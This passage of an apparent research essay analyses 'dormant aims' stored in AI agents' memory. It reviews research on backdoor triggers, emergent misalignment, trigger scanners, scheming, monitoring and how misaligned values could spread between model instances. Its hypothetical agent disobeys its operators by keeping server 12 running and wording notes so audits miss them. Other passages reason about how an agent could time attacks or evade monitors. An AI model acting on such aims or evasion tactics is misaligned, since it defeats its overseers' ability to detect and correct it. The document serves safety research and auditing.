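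The team then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so prompts that only resembled it set off the behaviour less often. A tester who tried likely triggers would then see fewer warning signs.

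Because Hubinger and colleagues inserted these triggers themselves, the experiment does not show how often models acquire them by accident.

### Triggers that nobody intended

Evidence of accidental triggers comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Developers can suppress this effect, for example by mixing good examples with bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested what misbehaviour remains after such measures.

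In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. When the poisonous dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions unrelated to fish, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then changed the questions to relate to the sea. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned, and when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, did not fall, so the misalignment could not be detected from that score either.

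The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mixture, but the detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave some even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

The effect was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, then asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

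| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary format | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary format | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With GPT-4o, a small share of good examples almost completely prevented misalignment in ordinary answers, but a fairly small share of bad examples still produced it in answers formatted as code. Despite this narrow trigger, the misbehaviour was broad, appearing in answers to questions about subjects such as marriage, gender roles and ruling the world.

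Dubiński and colleagues also tried the two kinds of training in sequence, first on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in code format, about ten times the rate in ordinary format. That is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, so the later training had removed most of the problem. Still, by the 3/r rule, a tester would need about 730 answers in code format for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

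### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Another defence is inoculation prompting. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable, so that training is less likely to turn it into a general habit. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction used to inoculate a model during training can itself become a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 harmless examples and 90 examples, all in the same unusual format, in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography. When asked their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent,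 but successfully inoculated models gave it close to 100% of the time when the instruction was present.

Some models also gave the name after the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The second case resembles similarity search, which can retrieve a note even when the request conflicts with it. But these results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases triggered the behavior.

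Two changes to the training reduced the effect. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's responses, and 11.6% after training on its own. In a similar test, adding written reasoning to the training data reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Developers often use both methods in reinforcement learning, so the highest rates here may overstate the problem in commercial models.

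In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that both the effect and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

### Safe in chat, misaligned in agentic work

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a setting closer to commercial training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, they studied models that became broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack, which means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agentic work.

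MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. The trigger was much broader than a secret phrase or a fishing trip, because an agent with tools and memory spends most of its time on agentic work. A test that used only conversations would miss the sessions in which such an agent can do the most damage.

Inoculation prompting worked better here, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Later attempts to reproduce that benefit had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, taught Llama-3.3-70B to reward hack on coding problems and found that it became misaligned without an inoculation prompt but not with one. They also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny did not follow the reward hacking with safety training on chats, so they did not test whether the split between chat and agentic work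 recurs.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

If testers cannot guess a trigger, they may be able to extract it from the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner for planted triggers like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It works because models often memorise the examples used to plant a trigger. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates 510 outputs with different settings. It collects strings that recur, ranks them by their effects inside the model, and tests whether the top ten change the model's behaviour.

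The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The trigger often did not have to match exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from it set off the behaviour about half the time.

The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues also focused on fixed triggers and left those that vary with context for later work. Accidental triggers are likely to vary with context. For example, "anything to do with the sea" is a topic, so there is no single string for a scanner to recover.

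Other methods have similar limits. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a rule for reading planted triggers from a model's weights. The rule found the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary test runs, but the models it names, such as GPT-2-medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, are very small by current standards. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed the searcher knew the bad behaviour. They recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

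The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" from a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. None of them triggered the behaviour, but a tester would know from them which subject to investigate.

### Weights and memory compared

| | Triggered behaviour in the weights | Stored aim |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the numbers that make up the model | In a passage of text |
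| How to read it | With tools that recover some triggers | By opening the memory store |
| How to remove it | Retrain or replace the model | Delete the note and any copies |
| Who has it | Every copy of the model | Every agent that uses the same store |
| What sets the trigger | Patterns in the training data | The note's wording, the search method and the other notes |
| Whether tests before release can reveal it | Yes, if they include the trigger | Only if the aim is already in the store |

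Anyone with access to an agent's memory store can read an aim saved there, but an aim learned in training is not written in the weights as a readable sentence, and asking the model is a poor substitute. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. This should have worked like an inoculation prompt, but after the models learned to reward hack, they scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The models' statements about reward hacking did not predict how learning to do it would change them.

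Matsuoka points out that removing one kind of problem leaves the other in place. A company that replaces its model but keeps the memory store will pass any stored aim on to the new model. If it rebuilds the store but keeps the model, any trigger in the weights remains. Replacing a model requires a version known to be clean, and the company must also withdraw any other models derived from the faulty one. Deleting a note from memory is much simpler, if someone also finds any copies.

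All copies of a model share the same weights, so when one user discovers a trigger learned in training, the developer learns something about every user's agent. Clean sessions from many users can also be pooled into a single test. Evidence about triggers in memory can be pooled this way only if users share a memory store, and Matsuoka warns that a shared store can spread a harmful note to many agents.

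Triggers learned in training stay in the weights until the developer trains the model again. They can form without anyone choosing them, and they can be hard to predict even for someone who has seen the training data. Anyone with access to the memory store can test whether a request retrieves a stored aim by running the request through the search, although the result can change as the store changes.

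A note in memory plays no part in an answer when retrieval leaves it out, but the weights take part in every answer. A tendency hidden in the weights can therefore appear in ordinary sessions without its trigger, as it did when GPT-4.1 was trained on poisonous recipes, so ordinary tests may give some warning of it.

Once active, an aim stored in memory is usually more specific than behaviour learned in training. The note about server 12 affects server 12, and anyone who checks the session record can read it in the context. When a question about a fishing trip triggers a misaligned answer, the misbehaviour can take many forms, and nothing in the context explains it.

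A developer can in principle run every test needed to find behaviour in the weights before release, but may not know which triggers to include. Dubiński and colleagues think a developer who does not know which training data were bad is unlikely to guess the trigger. Tests before release cannot reveal an aim that the agent has not yet written to memory.

### When a note supplies the trigger

The two kinds of trigger can combine, because a recalled note becomes part of the model's input and may contain a trigger learned in training. Dubiński and colleagues came close to demonstrating this by inserting the text themselves. In some tests, they began each question with a statement that the user was a professional Python programmer. Models that had trained partly on insecure code then gave more misaligned answers. An assistant with memory could easily save that fact about a user.

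Take a note that reads "User wants answers as Python strings". It is a preference and contains no aim. Let ρ be its retrieval rate, b₁ the rate of misaligned answers when it is in context, and b₀ the rate when it isn't. If the request itself contains no trigger, the overall rate is

r = ρb₁ + (1 − ρ)b₀

For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code in its training data, b₁ would be 22.3% and b₀ at most 0.4%. If the system retrieved the note in 5% of sessions, r would be between 1.1% and 1.5%. A test with an empty store would find at most 0.4% misaligned answers, and someone who read the store would find only a harmless preference. The same note would have no effect on the original GPT-4o, which gave no misaligned answers in code format. These numbers are illustrative, because Dubiński and colleagues used a direct instruction, and a recalled preference might be a weaker trigger.

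The nearest direct test is an attack study, *EvolvAttack* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models that process images and text to misbehave only when a visual trigger and matching memories occurred together. When the trigger appeared without the memories, the models misbehaved in about 0.5% of cases. The rate rose above 95% within 100 interactions as the agents worked and accumulated matching memories. After Zou and colleagues deleted all the matching memories once, the agent wrote new ones and the misbehaviour returned.

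The combination can therefore work, and cleaning the memory store may not be enough when the tendency is in the weights. But the result is weak evidence about whether this would happen by accident, because Zou and colleagues trained the models to depend on memory in this way. The memories also recorded the misbehaviour itself, unlike an ordinary preference that happens to match a trigger.

No published experiment appears to have tested the accidental version, in which a note from ordinary work triggers a tendency that the developer did not intend. It would be fairly easy to test with models like those of Dubiński and colleagues. Researchers could fill a memory store with ordinary preferences, including a few about code, and ask the same eight questions with retrieval on and off.

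## What dormant aims mean for theories of scheming

An agent that has behaved well in every session may have no unwanted aim, or it may be hiding one. Research on scheming mostly tries to tell these two cases apart. An agent with a memory store may also have a stored aim but behave well because nothing in its context mentions it.

### The argument in steps

The argument that such an agent is not scheming has five steps:

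- To scheme, an agent needs a goal that is present while it decides to conceal something.
- A dormant aim is missing from the model's context, so it cannot guide what the model does in that session.
- Good behaviour in that session is therefore not deception on behalf of the aim.
- Most test sessions do not match the aim.
- An agent can therefore pass most tests without any skill at hiding.

The third and fifth steps follow from the others, so the argument depends on whether scheming needs a present goal, whether a dormant aim is really absent, and whether tests miss it.

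### Does scheming need a goal that is present?

In ordinary speech, an embezzler is a schemer even when not embezzling. Carlsmith's definition, which concerns models that game training to gain power, also describes a kind of model rather than an act. In that sense, an agent could be a schemer all year but scheme on only a few days. The premise is more plausible as a claim about acts of scheming, because an agent that chooses to conceal something needs a reason that is active when it makes the choice.

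Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 defines misalignment in a similarly narrow way. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on it, misalignment is a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned only if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it and it could plausibly influence the output. By this definition, if an agent searches for hotels without retrieving the note about server 12, the note causes no misaligned computation in that search.

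However, an agent can decide to conceal something long before the concealment has any effect. Suppose the office agent expects the head of operations to object to keeping server 12 on, so it words its note so that only the overnight maintenance job is likely to retrieve it. Every daytime session then looks clean because of a choice the agent made while considering the goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit exercise in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to use its memory for a similar purpose.

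The premise therefore has to allow that the agent may have decided to conceal its aim weeks before the clean session. If the agent simply wrote the note and the system later failed to retrieve it, the agent made no such decision.

### Is a dormant aim really absent?

Leaving a note out of the context makes the aim absent only if the aim exists nowhere outside the memory store. An agent might have spared server 12 because training left it reluctant to shut machines down. The note would then be a result of that reluctance, which would persist even in sessions where the agent never retrieved the note.

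A clean session can also have the note in context. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a plain similarity search, this happened in most unrelated action tasks. A model that reads such a note and doesn't mention it could be concealing something, or it could have judged the note irrelevant.

Earlier effects of the aim may also persist. If the agent once edited a shutdown script to skip server 12, the script will keep skipping it in sessions where the note is not in the model's context. Running the script in those sessions involves no deception by the model, even though it still serves the aim.

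### Whose aim is it?

Philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are active in a person's mind, from standing desires, which a person has even when the desires are not active. Someone reaching for a glass of water has an occurrent desire to drink. A parent who wants to see a daughter graduate has a standing desire, which persists while the parent is asleep or filling in a tax return. A dormant aim looks like a standing desire that becomes occurrent when a request retrieves it.

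The comparison is weaker on the question of who has the desire. Whatever underlies the parent's wish is part of the parent, but the model's weights contain nothing about server 12. A different model could acquire the aim from the same store, and the same model would not have it if the store were empty. The standing desire therefore belongs at most to the model and its store together. On its own, the model has a general readiness to treat certain notes as instructions, which every copy of it shares.

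In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that notes outside a person's head can count as part of that person's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. It matters to their argument that Otto always has the notebook with him, can look things up easily, accepts what he reads without question, and wrote it down because he accepted it at the time.

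Agents meet these conditions to varying degrees. A file that loads in every session is always available, while a note that depends on a search is available only when the search finds it. Agents also don't accept their notes without question, and often ignored planted ones that were in context. An agent never accepted a planted note when it was stored, though it may have had its own reasons for a note it wrote itself. By Clark and Chalmers's standards, the case that an agent has an aim is strongest when the agent wrote the note, the note always loads, and the model reliably follows it.

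The answer affects what a test result means, because a model's weights can have no hidden goals while the agent a company uses, with a year of notes in its memory, has one.

### Passing tests without hiding anything

Developers often argue that a model is too poor at concealment to have hidden a bad goal from them. Anthropic relies partly on this argument to conclude that Mythos Preview probably has no coherent misaligned goals. In one evaluation, researchers gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, and an investigator agent tried to extract it over long conversations. None of the recent models could reliably keep it secret.

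Another evaluation tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate, because a model that misbehaved very rarely might pass an audit. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do this when the prompt included an obvious source of randomness or suggested a way to generate it. Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic settings without such help, every model's rate fell to zero.

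Models' difficulty with keeping secrets and rationing misbehaviour doesn't make a dormant aim easier to find. The password was in the prompt throughout, which Anthropic says may have made secrecy unrealistically hard, but a model can't reveal a note that is not in its context. It also doesn't have to ration its misbehaviour, because users' requests determine how often the system retrieves the aim.

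A rough calculation shows how much harder a dormant aim can be to detect. Suppose an agent with a bad aim in its context gives itself away in 2% of sessions. If the aim is always in context, the chance that the agent gives itself away at least once in 200 test sessions is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the system retrieves the aim in only 1% of sessions, the chance of a slip in any one session falls to 0.02%, and the chance of at least one slip in 200 sessions falls to about 4%, even though the agent is no better at hiding the aim when it is in context.

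Anthropic also expects that a model which attacked once would probably attack again and so give its monitors another chance. Suppose there are n good opportunities and the model independently takes each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

P(one attack) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability of attacking exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. That is 44% for three opportunities and approaches 37% as n grows. So with three or more opportunities, even a model that chose the best p would probably either never attack or attack more than once.

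Anthropic considers an agent's decisions on different requests roughly independent for the most common risks. A stored aim links those decisions, because similar requests tend to retrieve the same note. If twenty requests a year concern old servers, the agent may spare server 12 in most of them and be easy to catch, but with only one such request a year, monitors get at most one chance to catch it.

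The premise that most test sessions do not match the note's cue is most plausible for tests with an empty memory store and less plausible for tests that combine a filled store with real requests. Even when the premise holds, it removes the need for hiding only while the aim is dormant. Once the system retrieves the note, an agent that wants to keep it secret needs the same skills as any other schemer, and a monitor can read the note in the agent's context.

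### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic uses "coherent misalignment" for an assistant best described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent. Misaligned computation plays a causal role in most of what it does, even if it is careful enough to look harmless. In context-dependent misalignment, the assistant is more like a collection of sub-agents that different inputs bring out, and at least one of them is misaligned. The assistant may be genuinely safe on inputs that don't bring out a misaligned sub-agent.

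These are the ends of a spectrum. Anthropic proposes roughly measuring coherence by the share of possible inputs that would elicit misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect tools for reading the model's internals. For a stored aim, this share depends on whether the store's contents count as part of the input. It is zero when the store is empty, but when the store holds the server note, it is the share of requests that retrieve the note and lead the model to adopt its aim.

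Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more severe for four reasons. A coherent agent is more likely to be misaligned when the best opportunities for harm come up. It can take many small harmful actions that add up, and coordinate them across contexts. Its misalignment is also more likely to have appeared during training, so if the misalignment survived, training may have taught the agent to hide it. Finally, a model that rarely misbehaves can still help supervise other models, provided their failures are independent.

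The point about coordination applies least well to agents with memory. Anthropic says that context-dependent misalignment could be coordinated across contexts only if the misaligned behaviour had significant control over later inputs, or if the same trigger was reliably present in many similar contexts. Writing to a memory store gives an agent some control over its later inputs, and a note that matches a common kind of request supplies the same trigger repeatedly. The agent that spares server 12 and records having done so has already coordinated two sessions in a small way.

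Whether agents fail independently also depends on their memory. A supervising agent that searches the same store with a description of the task it is checking may retrieve the same note and find nothing wrong with leaving the server on.

The reasoning about training probably does apply to dormant aims. If an aim was written to memory after training, the agent was never penalised for expressing it openly, so it has less reason to be careful when it follows the aim. This makes the aim easier to recognise when it appears, but no easier to bring out.

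Misalignment that more inputs bring out is more severe but easier to detect, because an audit is more likely to hit on one of those inputs. Narrow misalignment can go undetected even in a hostile audit because the assistant really is aligned on nearly every input the auditors try. Anthropic therefore treats its audits as better evidence against coherent misalignment than against narrow misalignment, for which it relies more on monitoring and trial use inside the company.

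Trial use covers the requests employees made during the trial, with the notes their agents had then. Anthropic says the main remaining risk comes from changes in how staff use the model, such as new software around it that elicits behaviour nobody has seen. When an agent has memory, its inputs change even if the software and users stay the same, because every session can add to its memory.

### Did the distinction last?

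Anthropic was using the distinction before April. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report* (2026) from February both have a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment".

The August report kept the term "context-dependent" but divided the idea among three terms. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, misalignment is coherent if it aims at a goal or set of preferences that the developers disfavour, and pervasive if it appears over a broad range of inputs. It is context-dependent if it arises under conditions narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss it. The report rates severe, unknown, pervasive misalignment as very unlikely. It also rates the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low, but with less confidence.

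The August definitions suit stored aims better than the April measure does. An agent that keeps server 12 running whenever shutdowns come up pursues one consistent goal under narrow conditions. It would score very low on coherence by the April measure because few requests trigger the aim. The August definitions can describe it as both coherent and context-dependent.

Mowshowitz objects that the narrow context might be what makes the misalignment dangerous. A model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or only when it has the leverage to gain a great deal. Mowshowitz doubts that such misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind and thinks it might be more dangerous. The objection applies fully to a model that recognises such situations for itself. It applies less to a stored aim, because an agent retrieves a note about servers when servers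 come up, whether or not anyone is watching. The objection would still apply to a note that an agent wrote with cues that occur only in unsupervised work.

### From a dormant aim to a general one

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which Alex Mallen wrote in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how memory could turn an agent that schemes only in some contexts into one that schemes in all of them. "Memetic" here means that a value spreads from one instance of a model to another through what the instances write and read.

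In Mallen's example, an AI realises in some contexts that it dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does something trivial about this, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant filler. But occasionally it writes a prominent note, in a form people cannot read, to make future instances care more. Over time, this concern could become a value strong enough to motivate taking power over the company, for instance by secretly tampering with later models' training data.

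Mallen argues that goals of this kind generally tend to preserve themselves. An instance that wants long-term influence, unlike one with a preference about formatting, has a reason to make later instances want the same thing. An audit before release could find nothing because the AI schemed rarely or never at that stage. Auditors would also struggle to reproduce the later state. They could fill a memory store with invented memories, but the real ones would have come from a long chain of sessions in which only some notes survived.

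Mallen's 2026 Redwood Research post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, makes the stronger claim that spread during deployment is the most plausible near-term route to a consistently and adversarially misaligned AI. A model that acquired such goals in training would have to hide them through most of its training and auditing. A model that acquires them during deployment has no such goals to hide at that stage, so this route could become a risk in less capable models. Mallen still considered it quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning.

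Mallen lists other routes besides memory files. Instances could pass on a tendency through a shared codebase, perhaps unintentionally, or through the internet. Mallen cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of a character trait spreading during deployment. An instance with an ambitious goal could also start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, then alter other instances' prompts or memory files, or the servers that run the model.

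A stored aim can go from dormant to general in quite an ordinary way. For example, an agent might retrieve the server note during a shutdown job, then write a summary that mentions the exemption in connection with the hosting bill. The aim now has a second set of cues, related to the bill. MemoryDojo recorded this kind of copying when agents worked with planted instructions.

Whether the copies accumulate depends on a quantity like the reproduction number of an infection. Let L be the number of sessions for which a note stays in the store, ρ its retrieval rate, and c the chance that a session which retrieves it adds a copy that matches other requests. The average number of such copies per note is

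N = L · ρ · c

Suppose L is 500, ρ is 1% and c is 10%. Then N is 0.5, and if the copies behave like the original, the aim will produce an average of one further note in total before it dies out. If the retrieval rate ρ is 5% instead, N is 2.5, and the notes multiply until a size limit or a clean-up stops them. A store that never deletes anything has no fixed L, so even a rarely retrieved aim will eventually produce copies.

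An aim can also become general in one step if the agent copies it into a file that loads every time. In the earlier example with GPT-5.5, this would raise the expression rate of an action goal to about 14%, similar to the rate with a search for the five most similar notes. The rate for a conversational goal would rise only from 0.99% to 1.08%, because GPT-5.5 never used those notes in the unrelated conversations tested.

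Loading an aim in every session therefore does not make an agent pursue it everywhere, since the server note would still concern only one server. Coherent misalignment in Anthropic's sense also requires an aim with broader content, as in Mallen's example, where a complaint about one policy grows into a reason to take control. An agent might broaden its aim by reasoning that server 12 will never be safe while people can switch the server off, but the retrieval system does not push it towards that conclusion.

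In its April report, Anthropic expects such spread to be limited because the channels open to its agents, such as code and internal messages, mostly carry text that monitors or employees read. Somebody would probably notice if a large amount of unusual text reached hundreds of instances within a few days. This argument is stronger for a company's shared systems than for a private assistant whose memory only one user can open. It also applies more to complex plans and unusual triggers than to a one-line exemption that looks like routine administration.

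Mallen largely agrees with that analysis but says the rest of Anthropic's report does not account for it. Mallen also says that reports from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta do not discuss the risk. Mallen asks for a separate risk pathway for spread between instances. The August report added two pathways, but they concern interference with other AI developers and with governments.

### Would training have produced such goals already?

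One objection to Mallen's argument is that every model has already been through reinforcement learning, which tries out huge numbers of behaviours and strengthens whatever earns reward. Selection among memories is weaker and slower, and the weights that interpret the memories stay fixed. If reinforcement learning did not produce power-seeking goals, selection among memories probably won't either.

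The objection also points to a trade-off between the strength of selection and its time horizon. If a memory survives only by escaping a review six months later, selection can happen only twice a year. Memories that spread quickly should displace those that take longer to spread. On this view, the faults most likely to spread in the near future are those that training already produces, such as sloppy work and reward hacking. The objection is weaker when a developer worked hard to remove scheming during training but did nothing about it afterwards.

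Mallen replies that dangerous goals may arise without much selection. They could come from an unusually ambitious task, or from an AI reflecting on what it values. Long-term goals are also more natural in deployment. During training, a model's actions have almost no effect on the world after the episode ends, apart from changes to its own weights. In deployment, its work persists, and later instances can help or harm the same project. An AI that wants to finish a project therefore has a reason to care about what those instances will want. Mallen accepts that clean training lowers the risk of dangerous goals arising in deployment, but thinks this risk remains at least as large as that of scheming that begins in training.

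Critics agree that thinking about long-term consequences comes more naturally to models in deployment, but argue that text memories that turn a well-behaved model into a schemer would be very hard to find. Neither side has measurements of how often memories have this effect. Das and colleagues showed that notes can carry an induced misaligned goal into a later session, but their result provides little evidence about how such a goal would arise.

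The objection is strongest against power-seeking aims and has little force against ordinary ones. A colleague's remark or a misread email is enough to lead an agent to write that server 12 should stay on, without any selection. An agent can therefore accumulate many dormant aims even if hardly any of them would ever become more ambitious.

### How much text in the context can change

A recalled note can affect whether a model schemes only if text in the context can. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested this in four realistic settings where an agent could protect itself, acquire resources or guard its goals. They varied features of the agent, such as its system prompt and tools, and of the situation, such as the stakes and the degree of oversight.

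Without added encouragement, agents almost never schemed. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Agents schemed at high rates when the researchers inserted snippets designed to encourage agency and goal pursuit. Snippets from the prompts of real agent products rarely had this effect.

For stored aims, this means that an agent that rarely schemes without a note could still scheme often with one. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference in scheming came from a few lines of text. But a recalled note may have less influence than a system prompt, which carries the developer's authority and applies throughout the session. Notes from routine work are also probably more like the snippets from real products than the ones designed to cause trouble. The study therefore shows that text can produce scheming, but gives some reason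 to think that everyday notes rarely would.

Scheming in these tests was also easily disrupted. Removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 7% in one case, and more oversight sometimes raised it, by up to 25%. If behaviour that follows from a recalled aim is as fragile, it will depend on the details of the session as well as on retrieval. The same aim might then lead to scheming in one session but not in a later one with different tools.

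*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measures how 12 features of a situation, six strategic and six non-strategic, affect a model's unsanctioned behaviour. Applying this design to recalled notes could separate the effect of the aim in a note from the effect of simply adding text.

### Opportunities and plans

Anthropic's main worry about narrow misalignment is that something might reliably trigger it in situations that offer a good opportunity to do damage. According to the April report, this is likely to be rare but possible. With stored aims it should be common, since a relevance-based search retrieves notes on the subject of the request. The search retrieves the note on server 12 when somebody is about to switch off servers, which is the only time the agent can act on it.

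The search thus partly replaces a schemer's own judgment about when to act. To test whether Mythos Preview could choose good opportunities, Anthropic told it to attempt covert side tasks only when it was confident of success. In the most successful version, it attempted only one task in a test called SHADE-Arena, where it stayed undetected about 35% of the time. The same instruction made it less successful in a second test. An agent that is bad at judging opportunities can still receive a stored aim at a useful time.

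Retrieval based on similarity to the request brings back a dormant aim when the agent has a chance to act on it, but does not select for chances to act unnoticed. For example, someone who orders old servers to be switched off is likely to check in the same session whether they are off.

Mallen also questions whether monitoring would catch early, clumsy attempts to spread misalignment before one succeeds. An AI with no good opportunity may not try at all, so the attempts could cluster where they are likely to work. Mallen adds that an AI whose goal ends with the current task may take more risks because it cannot wait. An AI with a stored aim can wait, since the note will still be there next month. But to take advantage of this, it would have to expect a later request to retrieve the note, and it has no good way to judge this from inside one session.

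An agent that rarely recalls an aim also plans poorly for it. A schemer that always has its goal in mind can study its overseers, prepare in advance and give up a small gain now for a larger one later. An agent that recalls an aim twice a month learns nothing for the sake of that aim in between. Each time, it starts from whatever the note contains and may not know what it tried before. It could write down a plan with several steps and carry out one at each recall, but a long plan gives anyone who reads the memory store more to notice.

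A dormant aim is therefore better suited to harms that take a single session than to harms that build up over many. According to Anthropic, a model could damage AI safety research by doing slightly poor work on many tasks, but this would have to happen very often to have much effect. A model whose aim is absent from 98% of sessions can't do that. Sending a shop's backups to an outside address takes only one session, and so does leaving a flaw in code that nobody will look at again.

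## How to find dormant aims

If an aim can cause harm in a single session, an overseer has to find it before that session. People usually look for unwanted aims by watching what an agent does or asking about its aims, but both methods work poorly when retrieval leaves the aim out of most sessions. Examining the memory store is more promising, though researchers have tested only parts of that approach, mostly on other kinds of notes.

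### Watching and asking

Ordinary work rarely includes the cues that trigger a dormant aim, so an overseer may have to watch hundreds of sessions to see an agent act on it once. Developers also run audits that put a model in many tempting or unusual situations. In 2026, an Anthropic audit missed a test model whose harmful behaviour depended on accumulated memory, but monitoring the model's behaviour caught it.

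Asking the agent about its plans is quicker, but the question retrieves only notes that resemble it, so the agent can answer sincerely and still leave out server 12. If the store holds 500 notes and each search returns five, the agent needs at least 100 searches to see them all.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) measured a similar gap in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The researchers invented two users with about 83 personal details each and mentioned the details in chats, without asking the assistants to remember them. They then deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory. On average, asking about each detail separately revealed 19 percentage points more of them than asking "What do you remember about me?" With ChatGPT, the general question revealed 31% of the details and the separate questions revealed 71%.

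Asking separate questions also failed to reveal some details. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to another kind of prompt. Jarin and colleagues also knew which details to ask about, but someone looking for an unknown aim does not.

An agent can also misreport notes that are in its context. One developer, who logs every call to a home-built assistant, found that it had denied any memory of earlier conversations while its prompt contained passages from them. One passage stated the fact the assistant claimed not to know. The developer found one such denial in 88 calls, using a keyword search that may have missed others. The denial could have been a stock phrase, since many models have learned to say that they have no memory.

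### The same requests on saved copies of memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues developed a more systematic test. They divide a failure into three parts:

- the precondition, in which stored history puts something into the context that is incompatible with a safe response;
- the trigger, which is the request that causes the system to retrieve it;
- the violation, in which the agent wrongly uses what it retrieved.

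In their example, an assistant at a medical practice has notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the system retrieves the first patient's records, and the agent includes them in its reply. The server note fits the same pattern. The request to switch off old servers is the trigger, and the violation is leaving server 12 on against the user's wishes.

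To separate the effect of the memory from that of the trigger, the team ran the same requests on copies of the memory store saved as it grew, with the model without memory as a baseline. Because the requests stayed the same, a rise in violations couldn't come from the work itself becoming more sensitive. Each copy was read-only, so the test requests couldn't add notes that affected later results.

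The two simulated offices were a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. Violations rose as the store grew, both among requests chosen because they had caused trouble and, at lower rates, in a random sample of requests.

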